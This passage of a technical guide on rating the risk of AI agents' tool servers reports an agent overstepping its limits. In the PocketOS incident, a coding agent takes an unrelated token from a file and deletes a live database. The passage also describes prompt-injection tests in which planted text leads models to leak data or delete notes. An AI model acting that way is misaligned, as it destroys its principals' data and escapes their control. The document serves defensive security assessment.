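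| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | 487 | 128 |
| Privacy access | 406 | 155 |
| Network access | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

(The study's more detailed breakdown of the 370 servers adds up to 368, a difference too small to matter here.)

A company that checked each server alone would find the full combination of ingestion, privacy and network tools in only one of 680 servers. But 121 servers had only ingestion tools, 149 had only privacy tools and 89 had only network tools. Picking one server from each of these groups completes the combination, and there are about 1.6 million ways to do that.

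Some of those combinations are more dangerous than others. The researchers built ten chains from popular tools and ran each one ten times, with the host set to act without approval. Private data reached the test recipient in 36 of the 100 runs. One chain never worked, apparently because its tools had little to do with each other. In a further test of a single chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet sent nothing in 75 runs each, while some other models sent the data in most runs.

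The confirmed counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get. The sample is also small compared with the 21,643 servers that *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found in the public registry in August 2026. That paper, however, counts threats for each server separately. The best recent measurement of combinations comes from agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do.

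### Tagging each tool

The simplest way to score a combination of tools is to tag each tool with the conditions it meets, then list every tag that appears on at least one tool in the session. If the list includes all three conditions, the session is exposed to data theft.

The company can turn this into a score by rating how harmful it would be to disclose each kind of private data. If all three tags are present, the session's score is the greater of the highest disclosure rating and the highest tool score. Otherwise, it is the highest tool score. The rule also works with levels such as Medium and High.

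Suppose that disclosing customer records rates 90 and disclosing the inbox rates 50. `read_email` has a tool score of 5, and `send_message` has a tool score of 40 because nobody can unsend a message.

| Tools in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Highest tool score | Session score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database server | yes | no | no | 5 | 5 |
| Database server, `read_email` | yes | yes | no | 5 | 5 |
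| Database server, `send_message` | yes | no | yes | 40 | 40 |
| `read_email`, `send_message` | yes | yes | yes | 40 | 50 |
| All of them | yes | yes | yes | 40 | 90 |

The two email and messaging tools complete the dangerous combination on their own, because an inbox contains both private data and text from strangers. Adding the database raises the score from 50 to 90 because it puts more data at risk.

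The table assumes that only employees write to the database. If customers can fill in a field for delivery notes, the database also contains untrusted content, and the session with only the database server and `send_message` scores 90. The assessor can't tell from the schema of `run_query` who writes the data and has to ask.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, automated a broader version of this test. They tagged skills with eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden patterns. If Cap(*s*) is the set of capabilities of skill *s*, the test for a pair of skills *a* and *b* and a pattern *P* is:

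flag the pair if *P* ⊆ Cap(*a*) ∪ Cap(*b*)

The check takes less than a millisecond when a user installs a skill, but its accuracy depends on the tags. Wang and colleagues assigned tags by searching for typical wording and code. On a sample of 50 skills, their tags agreed with a language model's tags only slightly better than chance.

One wrong tag can hide a dangerous combination of tools. If an assessor makes 20 independent tagging decisions and gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 33%. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) tested rules that language models wrote for 114 real tools from four servers. The rules blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 sets of tools remained open to at least one attack.

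### Searching for paths between tools

A union of tags doesn't show whether data can get from one tool to another. If `send_message` could send only one of three fixed notices, an assessor might still tag it as a way for data to leave, but a fixed notice can't contain a customer record.

A graph can show how tools combine. *X-AgentRed* (2026), an automated method for finding weaknesses in agents, lists what each tool needs before it can run and what it produces or changes. It draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs, then follows the arrows to find longer sequences. In the example, `run_query` produces records that can fill the body of a message, and `read_email` can supply an address to send it to.

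This saves work because the assessor checks only pairs. The database server's 17 enabled tools and the two other tools give 342 ordered pairs, compared with 5,814 ordered sequences of three different tools. A company that writes its own agents could also derive a graph from the source code, as *AgentFlow* (2026) does.

However, a language model can turn almost any text into almost any other, so every tool that returns text may connect to every tool that accepts free text. With many such tools, the graph has arrows nearly everywhere and shows little more than the union of the tools' tags.

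The search becomes more useful if the company also specifies where each kind of data may go. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) reduces a range of harmful combinations to one question, whether data reaches a destination it isn't cleared for. For example, a customer's order could be cleared for that customer and for employees, and any path to someone else would count as a risk.

### Tracking what a session has read

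The host can also track whether the agent has read private data and untrusted content during the session. Once the agent has read both, the host blocks `send_message` or asks a person first. If the employee only looks up orders and messages a colleague, the message is sent as usual.

Security engineers call a session tainted once it has taken in untrusted content. The host has to treat the session as tainted for as long as that content could influence the model, which may be longer than one task. The NSA warns that long-lived or overlapping contexts can leak or blend information between tasks.

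The host or a gateway has to keep this record, since one server has no access to what the agent read from another. MCP no longer requires state to be kept between calls, though the Agentic AI Foundation notes that applications may still keep it. A gateway's record would omit calls to built-in tools that don't pass through it.

Li and colleagues tested a guard that tracks individual secrets to stop the agent from writing them elsewhere. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks that moved data from a browser to local storage, the guard reduced unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same. The test had only 39 pairs of runs.

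*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* reports better results for ChainCaps, which attaches permissions to each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result keeps only the permissions they share, so a later step can't restore a permission that an earlier one removed. On 82 tasks, the attack success rate fell from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, while the agents still completed at least 96% of harmless tasks.

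ChainCaps also depends on accurate information about the tools. In a separate comparison, expert-written rules blocked every attack and allowed all the ordinary work, while naive rules blocked 27.3% of attacks and let agents complete only half of the ordinary work.

### Proposed labels for private and untrusted data

None of the four hints marks private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish between reading data from outsiders and sending data to them. The Model Context Protocol blog quotes a suggestion for three labels that match Willison's conditions: `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`. The host would then block any tainted sequence of calls that combines all three.

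The draft proposal on trust and sensitivity would also label the results that tools return. Labeling results would suit `run_query`, because one query may return product names and another may return home addresses. Under the draft, a session's sensitivity could rise as results arrive but never fall. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still lists labels on responses as an open question.

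Like the existing hints, these labels could be false. A cautious host would therefore treat anything from outside as untrusted, and the company would decide for itself which of its data is private.

### Would every useful session be flagged?

Many useful agents need all three conditions. An assistant that answers customers' email has to read what strangers write, look up their orders and reply. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how far this combination restricts the use of agents. If every such session triggers the same warning, employees will learn to ignore it, and the security team won't know which session to examine first.

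The results from Wang and colleagues support this worry. Of their 1,520 skills, 57.2% matched a forbidden pattern alone, so a random pair would include at least one such skill about 82% of the time. Of the 211,575 pairs in which neither skill matched alone, 22.25% matched when combined.

Most of those matches were false alarms. Two language models judged each match in a sample of 200, and a human reviewer then made the final decision. After weighting for how common each pattern was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks. For the most common pattern, reading files and sending data over the network, only 2 of 20 matches were real risks. The reviewer could see the models' verdicts and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed, so a reviewer who couldn't see them might have reached a different figure.

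Even a real match shows only what an agent could do. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a script, and varied only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair flagged for this danger. A flag is therefore some evidence of severity, but the likelihood depends heavily on the model and the request.

Willison answers the objection by advising users to avoid the combination altogether. He considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure, since attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. That is a good reason to take a correct flag seriously, but it doesn't justify a test that is wrong four times out of five. Wang and colleagues' patterns also leave out untrusted content, so a test that required all three of Willison's conditions should flag fewer pairs.

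More precise tags would help. If `send_message` can reach only employees, it can't send data to outsiders. Disclosure ratings let the security team examine a session that scores 90 before one that scores 50. Tracking what a session reads delays the warning until it has read both private data and outside text.

For the assistant that answers customers' email, however, tracking would interrupt nearly every reply, because each one follows an outside email and a customer lookup. The company would instead have to restrict replies to the original sender and, since that sender may be the attacker, replace `run_query` with a lookup that returns only the sender's own orders.

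## Limiting which operations an agent can reach

Restricting replies to the original sender narrows the agent's permission scope, which is the set of operations and resources that a configuration or credential allows. A narrower scope can rule out the worst call that a tool permits, which should lower the tool's score. The assessor therefore needs one score for the risk before any limits and another for the risk after the company sets its limits.

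Keeping both scores is useful because limits can be removed. Suppose the company gives `run_query` a read-only account, and months later an administrator switches it back to the old account to repair a broken report. The risk returns to its earlier level, and anyone who had seen only the lower score would not know that the score depended on the read-only account.

A company may also have several remaining scores for one server. If the company's database administrators connect with full rights and everyone else with limited rights, each group's agents need their own score.

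### Which limits count

A limit should lower a severity score only if it makes the call fail even when the model attempts it, as when a database rejects a DROP TABLE statement. An instruction never to delete anything should not lower the score, because the model can still make the call and the server will still run it. The instruction may make deletions rarer, so the assessor can mention it under likelihood.

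If a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data, the Model Context Protocol blog also recommends network controls or a sandbox instead of hint labels.

The assessor should also record which program enforces each limit. If a host merely leaves `delete_table` out of the list it gives the model, another program with the same credential can still call the tool. If the server refuses the call, the limit applies to every host.

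### Separate servers and read-only modes

The coarsest limit is to put read tools and write tools on separate servers and connect most agents only to the read server. Those agents then have no write tools to call by mistake. But if the read server's account has write permission, a tool like `run_query` can still delete a table. The separation also ends when an employee connects both servers to the same agent.

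Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, at first gave its own staff only read-only tool servers. *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson) reports that people in engineering, sales and other departments then started asking for tools that could take action.

A read-only mode gives much the same result with a switch on a single server. GitHub (2026) says in its MCP server documentation that this mode overrides other settings, so a writing tool stays off even if the user requests it by name. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a test in which a server running in this mode was sent a direct call to `create_repository`, which was no longer on its list of tools. The server returned an unknown-tool error, so the mode does more than hide tools from the model.

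In read-only mode, GitHub's server keeps a tool only if its `readOnlyHint` is true. This removes unlabelled tools, which is safe, but keeps any writing tool mislabelled as read-only. On the customer-database server, a mode like this would remove `delete_table` and the two editing tools but keep `run_query`, which can delete the same tables. The Classmethod article notes that the protection depends on GitHub having labelled its tools correctly, and suggests combining the mode with a token with narrow permissions.

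A company can also apply the filter outside the server. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a rule that blocks every tool call unless the attribute `tool.isReadOnly` is true. The rule treats a missing attribute as false. An administrator can attach the rule to one project or to the whole organisation, so it doesn't depend on how each employee has set up an agent. A second attribute identifies the calling application, so a company can apply different limits to different agents.

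Google Cloud supports these attributes only in rules that deny access. The rule also relies on the tool's label, as GitHub's mode does. If Google Cloud enforced the rule for a tool like `run_query`, the call would go through because of the tool's current label.

Morrow (2026), who leads the development of GitHub's server, reports in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that only roughly 17% of users use its read-only mode. Most people kept the default settings, although changing them took only a small edit to a configuration file. The default settings include the group of tools that contains `create_repository`. A public catalogue that gives GitHub's server one score should therefore score it with the default settings.

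### Choosing tools one by one

The same server also accepts a list of individual tools to enable. Listing the tools to enable is safer than listing those to block. If the user blocks only `delete_table` and the developer later adds a tool called `delete_customer`, the new tool is available immediately. With a list of enabled tools, the new tool stays off until somebody adds it to the list. Enabling a whole group of tools brings the problem back, because any tool later added to the group is enabled automatically.

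This method can't separate operations that share a tool. For example, GitHub (2026) merged its tools for managing projects into three. One of them, `projects_write`, both creates and updates items, so a user can't enable creation without also enabling updates. The merger cut the text describing these tools by about half, which left the model more room for its task, but it also made permissions by tool name less precise.

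Cloudflare wanted control over individual tools without relying on each employee's settings, and built a shared layer called WriteGuard for its internal servers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that the company could not count on controls in the agent applications, because they work differently in each one and users can turn them off. WriteGuard assigns every tool one of four risk levels and a setting of on or off:

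| Level | Example | What WriteGuard does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Read Only | view a proposed code change | lets the call through |
| Minimal Impact | mark a notification as read | no worked example |
| Contained Write | comment on a code change | adds a label naming the agent, and logs the call |
| Critical | merge the change into the main code | blocks the call, because the tool is off, and logs the attempt |

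WriteGuard stops a blocked call before any of the tool's own code runs. Cloudflare turned off merging because a merge usually starts a deployment. The company is now offering the system to customers in a private beta.

The levels depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them. Cloudflare's sample configuration labels a tool that sends email a Contained Write, although sending an email can't be undone. Setting a policy for each tool also means that the same policy applies to a SELECT statement and a DROP TABLE statement sent through `run_query`.

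The labels WriteGuard adds can make an agent's mistakes easier to repair, although they don't limit what it can do. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an agent that closes thousands of tickets in an employee's name while he is closing others by hand. Without labels, the company can't tell which tickets to reopen. An assessor could reasonably give a lower severity score to a tool whose changes somebody can find and reverse all at once.

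WriteGuard's largest gap is that it checks only the calls that pass through it. At Cloudflare, an agent acts with the permissions of the employee it works for. If the agent found that employee's password for the code system and connected directly, WriteGuard could not stop it from merging code.

### Narrowing the credential

A narrow credential avoids many of these problems because the system that holds the data enforces it, regardless of how a tool is labeled or which route a request takes.

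Remote MCP servers can use access tokens, which are credentials with a list of permissions called scopes. A scope has a name such as `files:read`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules in the July 2026 revision:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should name the scopes that the client needs.
2. The client requests a token with those scopes, and the user authorises it.
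3. If a later call needs more, the server should refuse it with the error `insufficient_scope` and name the scopes required.
4. The client can then ask for a token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones, and try the call again.

The server may work out the required scopes from a call's arguments. The customer-database server could accept a SELECT statement with a read scope and require a delete scope for DROP TABLE, provided that its developer can find a way to tell the two apart.

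The rules make authorization optional, and servers that communicate with the host through a local program connection are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead. So an assessor can't assume that an MCP server has scopes.

A client may also receive too much access at the start. If the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. This is safe if the list contains only the minimum, as it is meant to under the protocol. But the Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, along with using scopes such as `*` or `full-access` that cover everything.

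Scopes also accumulate, because a client that requests more permissions should include the ones it already has to avoid losing access it needs for other work. An agent that starts with a read scope and gains a delete scope to remove one file may still be able to delete files after that task is done. The assessor should therefore score the widest set of scopes the client could obtain, not just those on its first token.

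A token for the tool server is separate from the server's login to the database. The specification forbids servers from passing on tokens issued for anyone else. A company could therefore give an agent a read-only token for a server whose database account can drop tables. The agent is then limited to reading only if the server correctly checks the token's scopes before each operation, so the assessor has to examine both credentials.

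The tools an assessor sees on GitHub's server depend on the type of token. With an older "classic" token, the server hides the tools that the token's scopes don't cover. With a newer fine-grained token, it lists every tool, and GitHub's systems refuse the calls that the token doesn't allow. An assessor who scored every tool on the fine-grained token's list would be scoring some calls that can't succeed.

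A classic token's scopes can be too broad to separate reading from acting. `actions_get` reads the details of an automated workflow and `actions_run_trigger` starts one, but both require the `repo` scope. A user who wants only the first has to disable the second by name or use the read-only mode. Combining limits is useful here because the token restricts access to the account, and the list of tools can let an agent read workflows without letting it start them.

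### Limiting resources and arguments

A limit can also apply to particular commands or data. AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage* describes how Amazon's cloud company does this in its MCP server for Valkey, a database that keeps its contents in memory. The server divides operations into three tiers:

| Tier | What an agent can do | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Read | read data | always |
| Write | change data, but not run destructive commands such as `FLUSHALL`, which erases everything | separate from the admin tier |
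| Admin | run high-impact operations | off by default; needs a server setting and a confirmation for each call |

An administrator can also start the server with `--readonly`, which AWS suggests for exploring live systems.

The write tier is useful because many agents need to change data, but very few need to erase all of it. An agent that can change any record can still do a lot of harm one record at a time. A company should give the write tier a lower risk score than the admin tier, but how much lower depends on what else the server blocks and how quickly someone would notice a long series of bad edits.

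The company could also limit which resources the tools can change. For example, it could let the editing tools' account change customer and order records but not invoices. A mistake could then damage a customer's address but not an invoice. The limit doesn't protect the records that the tools still have to edit, so the assessor has to score the worst call on those.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent used a token created for managing web addresses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, written the day after. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

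On Friday 24 April, the agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding application Cursor, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk). It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to a company's service. But it could do anything in PocketOS's Railway account, including deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume that held the live database. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

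The backups disappeared with the volume because Railway stored them in the same place. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Crane had not realised this. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

According to the model's later explanation, Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive Git commands unless the user had asked for them. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it did something, but Crane confirms that the rules were consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project's settings. They did not prevent the call to delete a volume, and read literally they didn't cover it, because that is not a Git command.

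The two accounts disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, whatever its purpose. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access:

- an account token, which covers everything in the account
- a workspace token, which covers one workspace
- a project token, which covers one project and can be limited to one environment
- a login for outside applications, with permissions that the user grants individually

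The token was the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A project token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent from deleting the live volume. But Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens by where they apply and mentions no way to limit them to managing domains, so Crane seems to be right that he could not easily have made a token for domains alone. With a project token for PocketOS's live environment, the agent might still have been able to delete the database.

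When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the old backup and was rebuilding three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers were already arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on its website, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used.

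Crane's later message and Railway's account are better evidence of the outcome than some press reports, which match his first post, written before the recovery. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treats the three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover it.

An assessor would still have been right to treat `volumeDelete` as irreversible beforehand. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked Railway to restore a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that `volumeDelete` deleted data immediately and permanently, while deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. A severity score should depend on whether a customer can count on recovery, and PocketOS had no reason to expect it.

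Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, says that deletions through its programming interface now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of the backups too. The delay makes a mistaken call less severe if somebody notices in time. If an agent deleted a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody looked until Monday, the 48 hours would be over. The change also doesn't reduce the permissions of an account token that an agent finds in a file.

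### Credentials outside the tool list

A score based only on the tools of PocketOS's MCP servers would not have reflected this danger. The agent deleted the volume by sending a request straight to Railway with `curl`, an ordinary command-line program, instead of calling an MCP tool. Disabling a deletion tool on an MCP server would therefore not have prevented the deletion.

The assessor could have recognized the risk from Cursor's built-in tools. An agent that can run commands can send any request for which it finds a credential, so the severity of a command tool depends on the credentials it can reach. The agent could delete the company's database with the token that Crane had stored, but with no tokens on the machine, it might only be able to damage the employee's own files.

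Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, where users sign in through a browser, choose which projects an agent can reach, and don't keep tokens on disk. He claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true at most of calls through that server. An agent that can still run commands and read an old token can do everything the token allows.

Morrow says that many MCP server users kept tokens in plain text where agents could reach them, and that these tokens were often long-lived and had more permissions than necessary. He gives no figures, but PocketOS's situation was evidently not unusual.

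The assessor should therefore search the files and settings the agent can read for credentials, look up what each one permits, and add its worst operation to the inventory as if it were another tool. For PocketOS, this would have added `volumeDelete` with a score near 100, because the backups were in the same volume. The company could then have deleted the token or moved it somewhere the agent could not read.

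### Rescoring the customer-database server

Suppose the company wants its agents to answer questions and correct customer records, but never to delete a table. The company starts with the original 20 tools and their shared account.

Disabling `delete_table`, the obvious first step, leaves 19 tools whose scores total 235. The mean falls from 16.5 to 12.4, but the maximum stays at 95 because `run_query` has that score.

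Moving only `run_query` to a read-only account isn't enough either. That lowers its score to 5, but `delete_table` still works through the old account.

To remove both routes, the company disables `delete_table` and moves `run_query` and the 16 lookups to an account that can only read. The two editing tools can't work with that account. They get another one, which can add and change customer and order records but can't remove a table. The new total is:

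16 × 5 + 2 × 30 + 1 × 5 = 145

Dividing by 19 gives a mean of 7.6. The highest remaining score is 30, for the editing tools.

| Configuration | Tools | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 20 | 95 | 16.5 |
| Read-only mode based on the developer's labels, same account | 17 | 95 | 10.3 |
| `delete_table` disabled, same account | 19 | 95 | 12.4 |
| `run_query` on a read-only account, `delete_table` enabled | 20 | 95 | 12.0 |
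| `delete_table` disabled and `run_query` on a read-only account | 19 | 30 | 7.6 |

The mean falls in every row after the first, but an agent can still delete the customer table in the next three. A company that judged its progress by the mean might stop at the read-only mode, which has the second-lowest mean in the table. That mode takes away the editing tools that employees need and still lets an agent delete the customer table.

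The assessor should report a score of 95 before limits and 30 after them, and explain that the score is lower because `delete_table` is off and none of the accounts in use can remove a table. Neither score covers the risk of disclosure.

The company should test the new setup by sending a DROP TABLE statement through `run_query` on a copy of the database and checking that the database refuses it. It should also change the old account's password. Otherwise, if the server runs on an employee's laptop and the old password is still in a settings file, an agent that can read files and run commands could use it to log in to the database directly, and the remaining score for that agent would still be 95.

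## Asking a person before a destructive call

If the company's database administrators need an agent that can delete tables, the company can't switch `delete_table` off for them. An approval step could still block wrong deletions and allow correct ones. How much it should lower the risk score depends on whether anybody sees the request and how often that person refuses a bad one.

### Who asks the person

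The host can ask the administrator before it forwards a call. It shows the tool's name and arguments, and sends nothing to the server until the administrator agrees. This works with any server.

The server can also request confirmation, but it has no screen, so it must send the question through the host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this elicitation. Its June 2025 revision defines three replies: accept, decline, and cancel (the user closed the question without choosing). Only an accept should lead to a deletion. Under MCP, hosts should also show which server sent the question, since a user may have several connected.

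Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a host has to declare that it supports elicitation, and a server must not send a question that the host can't display. With any other host, the server has to handle the call without a person's answer. Yao and colleagues point out that, under the specification, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but the specification doesn't define whether a server that can't send a question should proceed or refuse.

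### Failing open and failing closed

A tool fails closed if it doesn't run when it can't get an answer from a person. It fails open if it runs anyway. Yao and colleagues describe a database server in the official registry whose tool for dropping a database fails open. Four common hosts and agent libraries, including Cline and LibreChat, neither relay the server's confirmation request nor show their own prompt by default. When the server is connected to one of them, the tool will drop a database without asking the user, even though the server's developer wrote a confirmation step.

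Server developers and host developers may be relying on each other to check destructive calls. The server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default because its developer expects hosts to do the checking.

Other servers require an argument such as `confirm=true`. The server rejects calls without it and tells the model to retry with the argument included. The developer may expect the model to ask the user before retrying, but nothing forces it to. The model writes the arguments, so it can approve its own call. In 135 of 160 runs in which the user had requested a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first attempt, before the server had asked for confirmation.

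Yao and colleagues also tested the flag in their notes-server experiment, where planted text told the model to delete a second note. Each version of the server had 400 runs across five low-cost models:

| Server | Runs with the unwanted deletion |
|---|---|
| Destructive label only | 180 (45%) |
| Requires a flag; the planted text does not mention it | 127 (32%) |
| Requires a flag; the planted text mentions it | 172 (43%) |

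The flag stopped some deletions, but it made almost no difference when the attacker knew about it. Excluding DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which never deleted the second note, the deletion rate across all three versions was 50% (479 of 960 runs).

### How few servers ask

To find out how often servers confirm destructive calls, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 at random from the rest. A search program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models from different companies classified 366 of the flagged tools based on their code, and a third settled disagreements. The models classified 269 of these 366 as destructive.

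The researchers sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings. The shares also account for tools that the extractor did not flag:

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | nothing | 70% |
| T1 | labels the tool destructive, but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | asks the user if the host can relay the question; otherwise runs | 0.2% |
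| T4 | refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (T0 and T1) therefore have no confirmation on the server, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. With T2 included, about 99% leave the decision to the host or the model.

When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the extractor had not flagged 83% of the destructive ones, and none of those asked a person. One reason may be that the extractor looked for destructive labels and confirmation code, which tools in T0 lack. The flagged tools alone would have given a more favourable picture, since 28% of the flagged destructive tools were in T2, compared with 8.9% of all destructive tools. An assessor who searches for risky tools by name or label could easily miss the ones with the least protection.

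The correction relies on only 40 repositories, so the split between T0 and T1 is very uncertain. The interval for T0 runs from 43% to 88%. The combined figure is steadier, staying between 87% and 91% when any one repository with missed tools is left out.

To check the models, two people classified 60 tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on 58 of the 60 tiers. They were unsure whether four of the tools were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of the other 56. The researchers also tested the models on edited copies of real servers and on 30 artificial ones, whose correct tiers they knew in advance. Both models got every tier right.

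Elicitation is still rare. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mention it, and 19 of those use it by default before destructive actions, covering 168 tools in total. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to run, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and 30 run anyway.

### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues then traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. Seven hosts prompt the user. Codex CLI decides from the tool's labels, and Qwen Code has a language model decide. The other 32 hosts, 16 applications and all 16 SDKs, have no approval step by default, though 12 of the SDKs let a developer add one.

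A host that asks users for confirmation may not ask before every dangerous tool call. VS Code doesn't ask before calling tools labelled read-only. If it were connected to the customer-database server, it would ask before `delete_table` but not before `run_query`, which the developer labelled read-only.

Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in each application's code and found one in 37.2% of applications. Yao and colleagues checked whether approval operates in a fresh installation and found a prompt based on fixed rules in eight of 25 (32%). The figures are close, but the two studies disagree about the application 5ire. Majeed and colleagues give it as an example of an application that asks before each call, while Yao and colleagues record no approval by default. The developers may have changed it between the studies, or the step may exist but start switched off. If many applications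 have an approval step that is off by default, fewer than 37.2% ask users who keep the default settings.

Majeed and colleagues also found that 20.0% of the applications had neither an approval step nor a way to disable servers or tools. The largest group, 40.0%, logged calls and let users choose the tools in advance, but did not ask them about individual calls.

### Combining servers and hosts

A person sees a destructive call if either the host application or the server asks for approval. Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of 25 applications and found no enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. The host asked for approval in 31.9% and the server in only 2.9%. When they included SDKs, the share without enforced approval rose to 74.9%.

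These are shares of possible pairings, and they count a little-used application as much as a popular one. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the 60.7% to 47.5%, though the researchers had only documentation for those seven. A company should check the host it uses rather than assume the average applies.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if developers changed the defaults. The last column covers tools that the extractor flagged but the models judged harmless:

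| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation would help little because so few servers use it. Failing closed would make most of the tools unusable in today's hosts. It would also block some calls that a person had already approved in the host, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain approval, so that a server would refuse a call only when nobody had asked a person to approve it.

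Asking a person before calling any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive would close most of the gap. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that wrongly carry one of those labels, as `run_query` does. The true figure is probably higher, because counting the tools the extractor missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The drawback is many more prompts. Prompts for harmless tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% of pairs, though this counts only tools the extractor had flagged as suspicious. The 16 lookups on the customer-database server would cause no prompts because they are accurately labeled read-only. Developers can therefore spare users much of the extra work by labeling their tools properly.

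### Whether people read the prompts

People may pay less attention to each prompt when they see more of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls this approval fatigue and describes it as a problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which then asked before most commands and changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

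Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic has more direct evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

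The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an administrator with a real customer table. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

People did better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven, but 12 of 34 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some of the extra actions looked useful, such as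 calling the airport to confirm a flight, so a participant who approved one may have wanted it.

Fewer prompts did not help in this study. In a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and asked about the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the request. Participants in that group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were then asked about. But nobody saw more than 18 prompts, so the study can't show what happens over a long working day.

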